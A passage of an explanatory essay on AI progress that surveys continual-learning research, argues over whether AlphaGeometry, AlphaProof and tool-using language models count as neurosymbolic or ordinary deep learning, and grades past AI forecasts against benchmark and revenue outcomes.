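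This is a good reason to want learning after release, but it does not show that a language model is the wrong place to start. Javed does not object to pretraining, but he thinks developers would have to train a new model from scratch with algorithms that also learn how to learn. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" if each weight has its own learned step size, so that most weights barely change when a new example arrives. They have not yet shown this at the scale of a large language model.

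### Could notes and retraining be enough?

Some of Patel's readers thought ordinary engineering would be enough. One of them, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, replied that developers could fine-tune a model on its work every week and eventually every day. He expected better methods to replace this crude one, and gave even odds of flexible continual learning by the end of 2028.

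Ryan Greenblatt argued that reinforcement learning could resemble how people learn on the job, where they notice that something went well or badly and adjust. He thought models were worse than people at judging their own work and learned less from each attempt, but that these were differences of degree and already shrinking. He also doubted that a lack of learning was the main obstacle in most jobs. At the time, models failed at software tasks that took people three hours, too little time for a person to learn much on the job.

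In September 2025 the coding company Cursor reported that it was updating, several times a day, the model that suggests code in its editor, based on which suggestions programmers accepted. One new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them 28% more often. Javed counts this as continual learning but considers it inefficient, because it pools data from a huge number of users, and someone who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with all the other users.

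Patel returned to the subject in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies were paying for practice environments that taught models to use browsers and spreadsheets. He argued that this practice is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't. This dilemma is too simple, because a company may want a useful product in the meantime. A reader on Dwarkesh Podcast also suggested that practice in enough different environments might teach models how to learn. Patel expected early versions of continual learning within a year, but thought reaching human level might take another 5 to 10 years.

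### What researchers have built

Most products rely on stored notes. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's earlier conversations. That September, Anthropic reported that combining a memory tool with software that cleared out old material improved results by 39% on its internal test of long searches.

Notes can also get worse as a model revises them. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Qizheng Zhang and colleagues (2025) let a model repeatedly rewrite its own notes. After 60 rounds, it had 18,282 tokens of notes and scored 66.7%. In the next round, it condensed them to 122 tokens, and its score fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it scored without notes. Patel described a similar problem with Claude Code, which undid an improvement because its summary left out the reason for making it. Zhang and colleagues got better results by adding and editing separate entries instead of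 rewriting all the notes.

Other researchers store new knowledge in the weights. In October 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues, mostly at Meta, added a large table of memory slots to a model with about a billion parameters. To teach it new facts, they updated only the slots that those facts activated unusually strongly. The model's score on a test of older knowledge fell by 11%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts lowered it by 89%.

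In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT had a 7-billion-parameter model write study notes on a passage and train on them. They used reinforcement learning to reward the notes that helped most. Without the passage in view, the model's accuracy on questions about it rose from 32.7% to 47.0%. But the model forgot earlier passages as it studied more. In January 2026 another MIT group reported that a model could learn several skills in turn with little forgetting if its training targets were answers it had written itself with an example in view.

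Training at test time, which had worked on ARC puzzles, has spread to other tasks. A December 2025 method keeps training part of a network on the text it is reading. In a 3-billion-parameter model, it predicted text as well as full attention and ran 2.7 times faster at 128,000 tokens, but was much worse at finding a particular detail in the text. In January 2026, *Learning to Discover at Test Time* applied reinforcement learning to a 120-billion-parameter model while it worked on a single problem. This improved on the best known results in mathematics and graphics chip programming, for a few hundred dollars per problem. The aim was to find one excellent solution, so the results do not show that the model gained a lasting skill.

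Google's Nested Learning, published in November 2025, updates different parts of a network at different speeds. The fast parts adapt to the current text, while the slow parts change rarely and preserve older knowledge. Fellous and colleagues describe a similar division in the human brain, which consolidates new memories during sleep without much damage to old ones. Google's test models, which had at most 1.3 billion parameters, beat transformers of similar size on language tests, but that is weak evidence of how well they would learn from years of accumulated experience.

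### How to tell whether the limit has fallen

Existing benchmarks cover parts of the problem. CL-bench, which researchers at Tencent and Fudan University released in February 2026, gives a model unfamiliar material, such as the rules of an invented legal system, and tests whether it can apply that material. The best model at launch, GPT-5.1, completed 23.7% of the tasks. CL-bench measures learning within a single context, ARC-AGI-3 measures learning within a single game, and METR's agents start each task from scratch. No widely used benchmark appears to track a model over months of real work.

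Patel's standard would make a good test. He imagined an AI video editor that, after six months, understood his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would. A trial could give the model and a new employee the same assignments and feedback, then compare their work on new assignments at the end. The employer would also give those new assignments to a copy of the model saved on the first day, since any difference between the two copies must come from what the model learned on the job. An older set of tasks would show whether the model had forgotten anything. The trial should allow notes, retrained weights or both, as long as the developer did not build special training for that job.

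## Do the successes count as incremental deep learning?

A forecast about deep learning depends on details such as whether a model learns by retraining its weights or by keeping notes, even though an employer who tried it out for six months would not care. When AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 reached the silver-medal standard in 2024, Gary Marcus welcomed the result. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (2024), he called both systems hybrids and wrote that "there can be no path to AGI without neurosymbolic AI". An optimist could point to the transformer in each system and count both as deep learning with modest extensions.

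A system can be both neurosymbolic and a modest extension of deep learning. A neurosymbolic system joins a neural network to explicit symbols and rules, but it can still have a gradient-trained network at its core, which a modest extension requires. Similarly, a pessimist who predicted that scaling alone would fail and an optimist who predicted that modest extensions would succeed did not contradict each other.

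### Four tests

Four questions help to classify a system more precisely:

- Did gradient descent train its core?
- Is the architecture still a transformer?
- Did people write expert knowledge of the domain into it by hand?
- Would a researcher in 2020 have called the step ordinary?

Gradient descent is the most important criterion, but it is a lenient one, since even LeCun's JEPA, a rival to language models, would meet it. The question about expert knowledge reflects Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson". Sutton told Nature that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake".

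Answers to the question about 2020 are prone to hindsight bias, because a method tends to look obvious once it works. The best safeguard is to look for a paper from 2020 or earlier that did or proposed much the same thing.

### AlphaGeometry

Geometry proofs often need a point that is not in the original problem. To prove that a triangle with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C, one can add D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have three pairs of equal sides, so the angles at B and C are equal. Checking this proof is mechanical, but choosing D is harder because there are infinitely many possible points.

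AlphaGeometry splits the work accordingly, as Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*. A hand-written engine uses geometric rules and algebra to deduce everything it can from the diagram. For example, from a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d it deduces that b = d, because 2b and 2d both equal a + c. If the engine cannot reach the conclusion, a transformer suggests a new point and the engine runs again, for up to 16 rounds.

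Few geometry proofs existed in a form that a computer could read, so the researchers generated their own:

1. A program produced nearly a billion random sets of starting conditions.
2. The engine deduced all the facts it could from each set.
3. For each fact, the program traced the deductions backwards to find which conditions the proof needed.
4. Some of those conditions introduced points that the fact itself did not mention. The program moved these points from the problem into the proof, as if a solver had thought of adding them.

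This gave 100 million different theorems with proofs, of which 9 million included added points. The researchers trained a small transformer, with 151 million parameters, on all 100 million and then on the 9 million with added points.

They tested several versions on 30 Olympiad problems:

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0 |
| Engine alone | 14 |
| Engine, with GPT-4 suggesting points | 15 |
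| Engine, with human-written rules for adding points | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The hand-written engine alone could solve more than half of the 25 problems AlphaGeometry solved, so Marcus can reasonably count the system as support for his view. But the trained network was much better than the human-written rules at choosing which points to add to a diagram, as Sutton would expect.

AlphaGeometry is also very narrow. *Newclid* (2024), which introduces a more user-friendly replacement, points out that AlphaGeometry cannot use the Pythagorean theorem, which any human contestant at its level could. Trinh and colleagues acknowledge that extending the method to another branch of mathematics would require a new engine and experts to build it.

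*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the improved system solved 42 of 50 problems, compared with 16 for its engine alone. OpenAI's o1 and a Gemini reasoning model solved none. Part of the improvement came from adding more hand-written structure to the system's formal language, which raised the share of Olympiad geometry problems it could express from 66% to 88%.

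However, the network did equally well when Chervonyi and colleagues translated its training data into English. It could also write full proofs, which suggested to them that language models might eventually work without a symbolic engine. Five months later, the language models that reached the gold threshold at the 2025 Olympiad solved its geometry problem in plain English. This was only one problem, but it shows that a language model can solve an Olympiad geometry problem without a hand-written engine.

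### AlphaProof

AlphaProof works in Lean, where people usually build a proof by applying tactics. A tactic is a small program that advances the proof by a step, such as splitting a statement into two cases. After each tactic, Lean shows what is left to prove.

Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe how they trained a transformer with 3 billion parameters to choose tactics:

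1. The network learned to predict the next token in about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text.
2. It then learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from Lean proofs that people had written.
3. A version of Gemini translated about a million ordinary problems into some 80 million Lean statements. Even a mistranslation was useful, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove it.
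4. AlphaProof attempted these statements. The network suggested tactics and estimated how much work remained, a search program explored the most promising sequences, and Lean checked every step.
5. The network trained on the successful attempts, and the cycle continued.

Each tactic lowers the score by one point, so short proofs score best. If the goal splits into two parts that need 3 and 7 more tactics, the score is −7 instead of −10, because only the longer part counts. For the hardest problems, the system also generated many variants of each one and trained on them before trying the original again.

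LeCun has objected that logical reasoning can't be made compatible with gradient-based learning because logic is discrete. A proof checker only accepts or rejects a proof, so it provides no gradient to follow. AlphaProof avoids this problem by using reinforcement learning, which can train a network on the verdicts of Lean, its proof checker, without passing a gradient through Lean. LeCun's objection may still apply to building logic into a network, but it does not rule out training a network with a separate checker.

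AlphaProof contains much less hand-written expertise than AlphaGeometry. Lean's rules and library cover mathematics in general and do not specify how to find a proof. But Marcus reasonably called the human translation of the 2024 problems "a kind of cheat". Translation is still a bottleneck for geometry systems of this type, according to *NL2AGBench* (2026). The plain-language systems of 2025 did not need it, but they also lacked the symbolic part that Marcus had praised.

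Most of the ideas behind both systems were familiar by 2020. Trinh and colleagues say that their combination of a language model and a symbolic engine follows "standard settings", and cite GPT-f, a 2020 OpenAI language model that suggested proof steps. AlphaProof's search is based on AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 board-game program. In 2020 Christian Szegedy, then at Google, also proposed training a system on mathematics translated automatically into formal language.

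### Models that reason in plain language

Google and OpenAI said their 2025 Olympiad models relied on reinforcement learning and extra computation while answering. Google also gave its model a collection of good solutions and some general hints on Olympiad problems. The model received this expert help as text, as a contestant would from a textbook, rather than as rules applied by an engine. The companies' announcements gave too little detail to judge how ordinary the training was.

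Reasoning models without tools are easier to classify, because DeepSeek published its method. They depend on a checking program only during training. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to improve language models' summaries by 2020, so the technique was not new.

The table applies the four tests to each kind of system:

| System | Gradient-trained core? | Transformer? | Hand-written domain knowledge? | Ordinary in 2020? |
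|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | Only the network, not the engine | Yes, the network | A great deal | Mostly |
| AlphaProof | Yes, with a separate search program and checker | Yes | Little beyond Lean and its library | Mostly |
| 2025 Olympiad systems | Yes | Probably | Hints and sample solutions | Unclear |
| Reasoning models without tools | Yes | Nearly always | No | Yes |
| Models that run code | Yes, with a separate interpreter | Nearly always | Usually not | Yes |

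An ordinary step could still have surprising results. Few people in 2020 expected reinforcement learning on checkable answers to improve models' performance in mathematics as much as it did.

### Does running code make a model a hybrid?

Marcus (2025), in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, argued that companies had adopted his neurosymbolic approach without admitting it. When OpenAI's o3 writes a Python program and runs it, a symbolic system does part of the work. Marcus also cited an xAI graph in which Grok 4's score on a hard exam rose little with further training but much more with tools. He quoted François Chollet, who considers it obvious that a language model combined with a code interpreter is neurosymbolic.

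Other researchers use the term "neuro-symbolic" the same way. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, call the field a "broad church", and Bunescu's university lecture *Neuro-Symbolic AI* includes tool use in it. In 2017 researchers used reinforcement learning to train a network to write programs for a conventional interpreter, and named the result Neural Symbolic Machines. So the label fits, and the step was also ordinary by 2020.

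Marcus also has a fair complaint against Geoffrey Hinton, who in 2018 compared hybrids to adding electricity to a petrol engine instead of building an electric car. Hybrids have turned out to be very useful, if running Python is enough to make a system a hybrid.

The usual reply is that a network that chooses to run a program is no more a hybrid than a person who uses a calculator, since using one doesn't show that the person's brain works by explicit rules. People invented calculators because they make mistakes in long sums, so a network that needs one shares a human weakness. Marcus says that OpenAI built in its models' ability to call code instead of letting them learn it, but OpenAI said that it used reinforcement learning to train o3 to decide when to use its tools.

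The reply works well for o3 but poorly for AlphaGeometry, whose engineers decided in advance that the engine would run in every round. It also fails when the tool does the task being tested. A student who uses a calculator in a mental arithmetic exam has not shown skill at mental arithmetic. In the planning study by La Malfa and colleagues, GPT-5.4 solved far more of the disguised block problems when a conventional planner did the planning, so the higher score is weak evidence of whether the network can plan.

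Researchers can test how much a tool contributes by removing it. OpenAI's o4-mini did nearly as well on a mathematics contest without Python as with it, so most of its score came from the network. Researchers can also keep the software the same and change the network. GPT-6 Astra scored far higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 in the same harness, so the difference must come from the models.

Marcus's argument about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lacks these comparisons. After the agent's source code leaked, Marcus argued in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that Claude Code was better because it was neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. His evidence was a 3,167-line component with 486 branch points. The component does consist of explicit rules, but so does most ordinary software. To support his conclusion, someone would have to put a much weaker model into the same program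 and find that it still worked well.

### How each side can avoid being wrong

Pessimists can redefine what deep learning lacks after a system acquires it. In 2024 Marcus wrote that language models "literally can't sanity-check their own work". Reasoning models soon began to find and correct some of their own mistakes. In 2025 he attributed part of their success to techniques borrowed from symbolic AI, such as searching through several solutions and combining the results. If a language model stops counting as a pure language model once it can check its work, no result could have shown his 2024 claim to be wrong.

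The category "neurosymbolic" has also grown very wide. R&D World reports that Marcus counts AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, as neurosymbolic, and that he told the Royal Society AlphaFold 3 was his favourite example of any AI. Yet the core of AlphaFold 3 is a neural network trained by gradient descent, and its designers removed some of the hand-built protein geometry used in AlphaFold 2.

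In Marcus's defence, he has argued for hybrids since 2001, and in 2020 he listed knowledge, reasoning and models of the world as further requirements. He is therefore repeating an old position when he says now that Claude Code is only a starting point. His position is weaker, however, because he never said how much symbolic machinery a system would need to confirm it.

Optimists can do much the same by calling every new method scaling. In January 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, described three scaling laws, for pretraining, post-training and computation while answering. Hubert and colleagues call AlphaProof's search and its training on variants of a problem "scaling mechanisms". In one sense they are, because AlphaProof solved more problems when given more computation. Raising the search budget from 2 minutes to 12 hours on one of Google's AI chips, a factor of 360, increased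 the share of problems solved by over 10 percentage points on two benchmarks. Training on variants, which used far more computation than that, added another 15 points.

But somebody had to invent training on variants before anyone could apply more computation to it. When Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws in 2020, scaling did not include new methods. Anyone who predicted then that scaling would be enough can't count the success of reinforcement learning as confirmation just because it also improves with more computation. Marcus is right that his 2022 criticism was about scaling in that earlier sense.

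Fixing the criteria in advance prevents some of this. In December 2024, Marcus made a bet with Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, about ten tasks, such as quickly learning almost any new video game and writing legal briefs without invented cases. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, according to judges both men accept. Ten completely separate systems would not count, and the suggested limit for each task is about $1 million of computation and ten person-weeks of work.

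Marcus and Brundage's bet is about what a system can do, so it permits any method. If Brundage wins, Marcus could still attribute the success to hybrid systems. A bet about deep learning would also need terms specifying which tools the system may use, who may write rules for it, and whether its core must be a gradient-trained network.

### Which answer each success supports

None of these systems supports the claim that scaling alone is enough. Even the reasoning models without tools needed reinforcement learning on top of pretraining.

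AlphaGeometry best supports the view that a different kind of system is necessary, because its network depended on a hand-written engine. That support has weakened now that language models have solved an Olympiad geometry problem without such an engine. AlphaProof fits the moderate view that scaling with modest extensions is enough, but its reliance on Lean also shows the value of an exact symbolic checker.

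The reasoning models are the clearest evidence for the moderate answer, followed by the 2025 Olympiad systems, whose methods are less well known. Models that run code are also evidence for it, as long as the network decides what to compute and the tool is general. These models support Marcus's prediction that combining networks with symbols would be useful, but they don't show that AGI needs a new kind of method, because their core is still a large gradient-trained network. None of these successes rules out that need, since a new method might be necessary only for abilities that no system has yet, such as learning a job over several months.

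## How accurate have the predictions been?

Marcus and Brundage's bet has a deadline, a list of tasks and a way of choosing judges. Most famous predictions about AI have none of these, so people can argue for decades about whether they came true. The evidence is better from 2021 onwards, because organisers of contests and surveys have asked hundreds of people for numerical forecasts of particular results by particular dates.

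### Early verdicts

The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", expected ten men to make "a significant advance" in two months, according to Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”*. In 1958 two participants, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. Their program had already proved 38 theorems from a famous treatise on logic, and they thought chess and mathematics needed the same kind of search, guided by rules of thumb.

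In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 29 years after their deadline. It could examine 200 million positions a second, and it relied much more on speed than Simon and Newell had expected.

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher on machine translation, concluded in 1960 that fully automatic, high-quality translation was not feasible. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen", from a story in which little John is looking for his toy box. A reader knows that this pen is a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel argued that a program would need a universal encyclopedia to work this out, and he called the idea of supplying one "utterly chimerical".

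He was right about what was missing, and translation programs kept making such mistakes for decades. Language models now handle sentences like this because they learn roughly how big boxes and pens are from their training text, without anyone having to write the encyclopedia.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI research to alchemy in a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation. *AI prediction case study 2*, part of a 2014 study of famous AI predictions by Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, calls much of Dreyfus's paper "astoundingly prescient". Dreyfus had noticed that AI projects tended to start with a success, followed by grand claims, unexpected difficulties and disappointment, and he correctly predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade too. He also gave good reasons: words are ambiguous, their meaning depends on context, and people recognise objects by processes they aren't conscious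 of.

Dreyfus took these points too far. He suggested that computers might be near the limit of what they could do and that intelligent machines would have to be non-digital. Armstrong and colleagues point out that digital computers later beat everyone at chess and won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and that Dreyfus did not foresee researchers finding new methods. Today's neural networks run on digital computers and are good at recognising objects and using context, so his objections applied to the hand-written programs of his day and not to computers in general.

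In 2016, when networks were improving quickly at recognising things in images, Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he allowed it might take ten. But in 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology. That year Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

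Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, which also includes advising other doctors and deciding which scans a patient needs. *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* describes overlooking the rest of the job as a common mistake among people who know a profession only by its visible output. It compares them to an inventor of the typewriter who announces that writers are obsolete.

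In these cases the optimists were wrong about when the methods would succeed, and the sceptics were wrong about what the methods could not do. Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* is an example of the sceptics' error, because it was right about single units but wrong about what more layers could do.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the scores for the end of June in each of the next four years. They gave probability distributions as well as single numbers, and each question had a $5,000 prize pool.

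When the forecasters made their predictions, the best system scored 6.9% on MATH, a set of school contest problems, and they expected 12.7% by June 2022. Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in* that the actual result was 50.3%, from a Google model released on the day of the deadline. On the exam questions in MMLU, the forecasters expected 57.1%, and the best model got about 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of their distributions. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected on recognising actions in video, but somewhat slower on resisting adversarial attacks.

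Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, which may have made their distributions too narrow. But Steinhardt had also paid another group, Samotsvety, to predict the MATH score for 2026 without that restriction, and 50.3% was already around the 75th percentile of its forecast. He had been surprised that the Hypermind forecasters expected more than 50% by 2025. The best score by the start of 2025 was 94.8%.

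One of his readers pointed out that researchers had tried only a few systems on MATH by 2021, so the low scores were weak evidence of how hard it would be to do better. On Lambada, an older language test, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. It seems forecasters could have avoided misreading the low scores by looking at how quickly scores rose on other new benchmarks and allowing for a similar jump.

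In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that MATH accuracy reached 69.6% in the second year, slightly below his median, while MMLU accuracy came out above it. Both results were well within his range. He had listed most of the sources of improvement in advance but forgot that larger models would also have more training data. He judged the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus slightly better than himself and the Hypermind forecasters the worst.

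Forecasts made years in advance are a better test of a crowd's foresight than its final forecast. Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) has a final community median of 95%, almost exactly the 94.8% that models reached. But forecasters could update their answers until the question closed on 1 January 2025, and by then the best models' scores were already public.

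### Olympiad gold and the Brier score

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in AI or other subjects, and others were superforecasters, a title for the most accurate participants in earlier contests. Superforecasters were about 1.5% of a self-selected group, according to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024).

One question was about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance to the result that occurred, gold-level performance by July 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. The usual way to mark such a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast f and the outcome o:

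Brier score = (f − o)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. For the Olympiad question,

superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95

experts: (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84

Someone who answers 50% to every question always gets a Brier score of 0.25. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, superforecasters averaged 0.081 over a large set of questions. Both Olympiad forecasts were very poor by comparison. The Brier score also understates the difference between them, since the experts had thought gold nearly four times as likely as the superforecasters had.

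A single question is weak evidence about a forecaster, though. If someone gives many events a 2.3% chance and is perfectly calibrated, about one in 43 of those events will happen, and the forecaster will score 0.95 on each. The results on the tournament's other AI benchmarks are more worrying, because forecasters thought them unlikely too. Superforecasters gave the results on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a reading test) chances of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%, and experts gave 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. But the same advances in language models produced all these results, so they count as fewer than four independent mistakes.

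Steinhardt notes that before the superforecasters learned of Google's 2022 result on MATH, they were 95% sure that the best score in 2024 would be below 55%. Even in mid-July 2025, a year after DeepMind's silver medal at the Olympiad and about a week before the gold-level results, the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* put the chance of gold by the end of the year at 45%.

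The forecasters in FRI's tournament were not pessimistic about technology in general, since they expected clean hydrogen to become cheaper than it did. The median forecast for its 2024 price was $4.50 per kilogram among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts, but the actual price was $7.50. Across all 38 settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither group's individual forecasters beat two simple programs, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Those programs did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen.

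*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an early survey of AI researchers, cited such trends as a reason to think experts could predict AI. It argued that progress over longer periods is often regular, even though nobody can foresee an individual breakthrough. MATH is a difficult case for that argument, because one model raised the score from about 7% to 50%. Even so, extending the trend would probably have been better than expecting it to slow down.

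### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

People who follow AI closely have done better on recent benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores a survey of 421 people, most of them recruited through a newsletter and social media:

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
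| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

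The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI announced a score of 24% for o3 around the time of the survey and the organisers added it to the question. Even so, most of the benchmark forecasts were close. The respondents were unusually optimistic about deep learning, since half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. But those who expected this by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. People who agree about next year's test scores can still disagree about whether high scores will lead to human-level AI.

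FRI now surveys LEAP, a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares the panel's forecasts, including Benjamin Todd's own, with 18 months of results. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, and he was more optimistic than most of the panel. In August 2025 he predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. They reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted that by the end of 2026 they would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a difficult programming test, and they reached 53% a year early.

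Most of the panel expected models' 80% time horizon on METR's tasks to reach three hours by the end of 2026. It reached three hours in April. Todd thinks his own forecasts were too low for two reasons. He did not know whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought of scores as rising by a fixed number of points, when a rise from 2% to 4% can reflect as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

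Progress in mathematics surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd cites, the median date for AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. If the autumn's proofs survive review, his forecast has a Brier score of 0.86. Aidan McLau had given 60% odds that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve such a problem in 2025. None did, so his forecast scored 0.36, but he was much closer to the actual date than most researchers.

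*AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress, predicted that capabilities would improve a little faster than they have. Early in 2026 the AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the scenario, estimated that its numerical measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace in 2025. By October Todd was citing an estimate from the project of 70% to 90%. The scenario underestimated revenue. It predicted that the leading company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, but Anthropic was earning at a rate of around $65 billion. Its most dramatic forecasts, in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent, are for 2027, so these results are little evidence of how accurate those forecasts will be.

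Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog about AI, made ten forecasts in January and graded them in August, with more varied results. In each of five areas, the author gave AI an 80% chance of completing an easier task and a 20% chance of completing a harder one. In mathematics, AI systems had already completed the easier task, solving the hardest Olympiad problem, and at least in spirit the harder one, writing a paper good enough for a top journal. But nobody had reported an AI organising a whole wedding, and even the easier task, a children's birthday party, was in doubt. The author thought that milestones overall were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but admitted that she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which also tend to be easier for AI.

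### Test scores and the economy

Forecasters can underestimate how well AI will do on tests and still overestimate its effect on the economy. Richard Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, agrees that people who predicted rapid improvement were right, but asks where the growth and the job losses are. Patel, quoted by Epoch AI, thinks models become impressive as quickly as optimists expect but "more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict".

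Forecasts of job losses have often been far too high. Brooks (2017) discussed a news story claiming that robots would take half of all jobs in 10 to 20 years. Its chart appeared to show the number of American grounds and maintenance workers falling from a million to 50,000. Brooks knew of no robots doing that work at the time. He cited the futurist Roy Amara, who said that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. That seems a fair description of computers, but Amara didn't specify when the short run ends, so almost any result can fit his claim.

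Todd says that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now. But most underestimated revenue. Superforecasters thought that OpenAI and Anthropic together would be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may be too high.

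Respondents to the 2025 survey underestimated revenue by a factor of nearly two, and Epoch AI considered whether an outdated starting figure was to blame. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based partly on data from August 2024, but the true figure by the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, well short of the actual $30.4 billion, so they had mainly underestimated growth.

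Two other people, Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus), bet on whether the AI market would collapse by the end of 2026, as described in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*. A collapse requires at least two of three things: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, and a quarter with less than $8.5 billion of data-centre revenue at Nvidia. The odds implied a one-in-six chance of a collapse. The AI companies' revenue is now many times higher than those thresholds.

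These results are compatible because revenue measures what customers pay, while employment depends on whether a system can take over a whole job. A company may pay a lot for an assistant that makes its programmers faster and still need all of them. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark tasks are too tidy to predict performance on real work. He reports that between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could do with 80% success inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. This evidence covers only five months at one company, but it is consistent with the trouble that models have with work nobody can check quickly.

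### Dates from company leaders

Executives have missed several dates for specific achievements. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor grades forecasts about 2025, most of which overestimated progress. Elon Musk, who had missed his deadlines for self-driving cars for years, said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the following year. Taylor marks this mostly false, though models' uneven abilities make it hard to judge. In March 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Taylor marks this false too, at least in the sense that matters, because the number of lines is a poor measure of the work.

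In March 2026, Marcus wrote in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that projections of imminent AGI had been far off. That is a fair criticism of anyone who expected AGI by 2025. Todd thinks company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that interpreting their "in six months" as 6 to 18 months would have worked well. His rule works better for test scores and tools than for claims about superhuman intelligence. Musk moved his date again in 2025, saying that AI smarter than any human at anything might arrive that year and certainly would in 2026.

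Sceptics have also been wrong about dates. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said that world-class AI mathematicians were likely within a year. According to Todd, Marcus called this "pure fantasy". By summer 2026 models were solving open problems, and by November one had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, so Schmidt's prediction was off by a few months at most.

### Barnett and Besiroglu's offer

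Bets make people agree on terms in advance, although Alexander's bet about image models shows that they may still disagree about who has won. In 2022 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who thought human-level AI was further off than many people expected, offered an even bet that at most one event from a list would happen before 2026. The list included:

- a score above 80% on every subject in MMLU
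- a training run on hardware that would cost $1 billion to buy, or one of more than 10³⁰ operations
- a score above 90% on MATH without a calculator
- Olympiad gold
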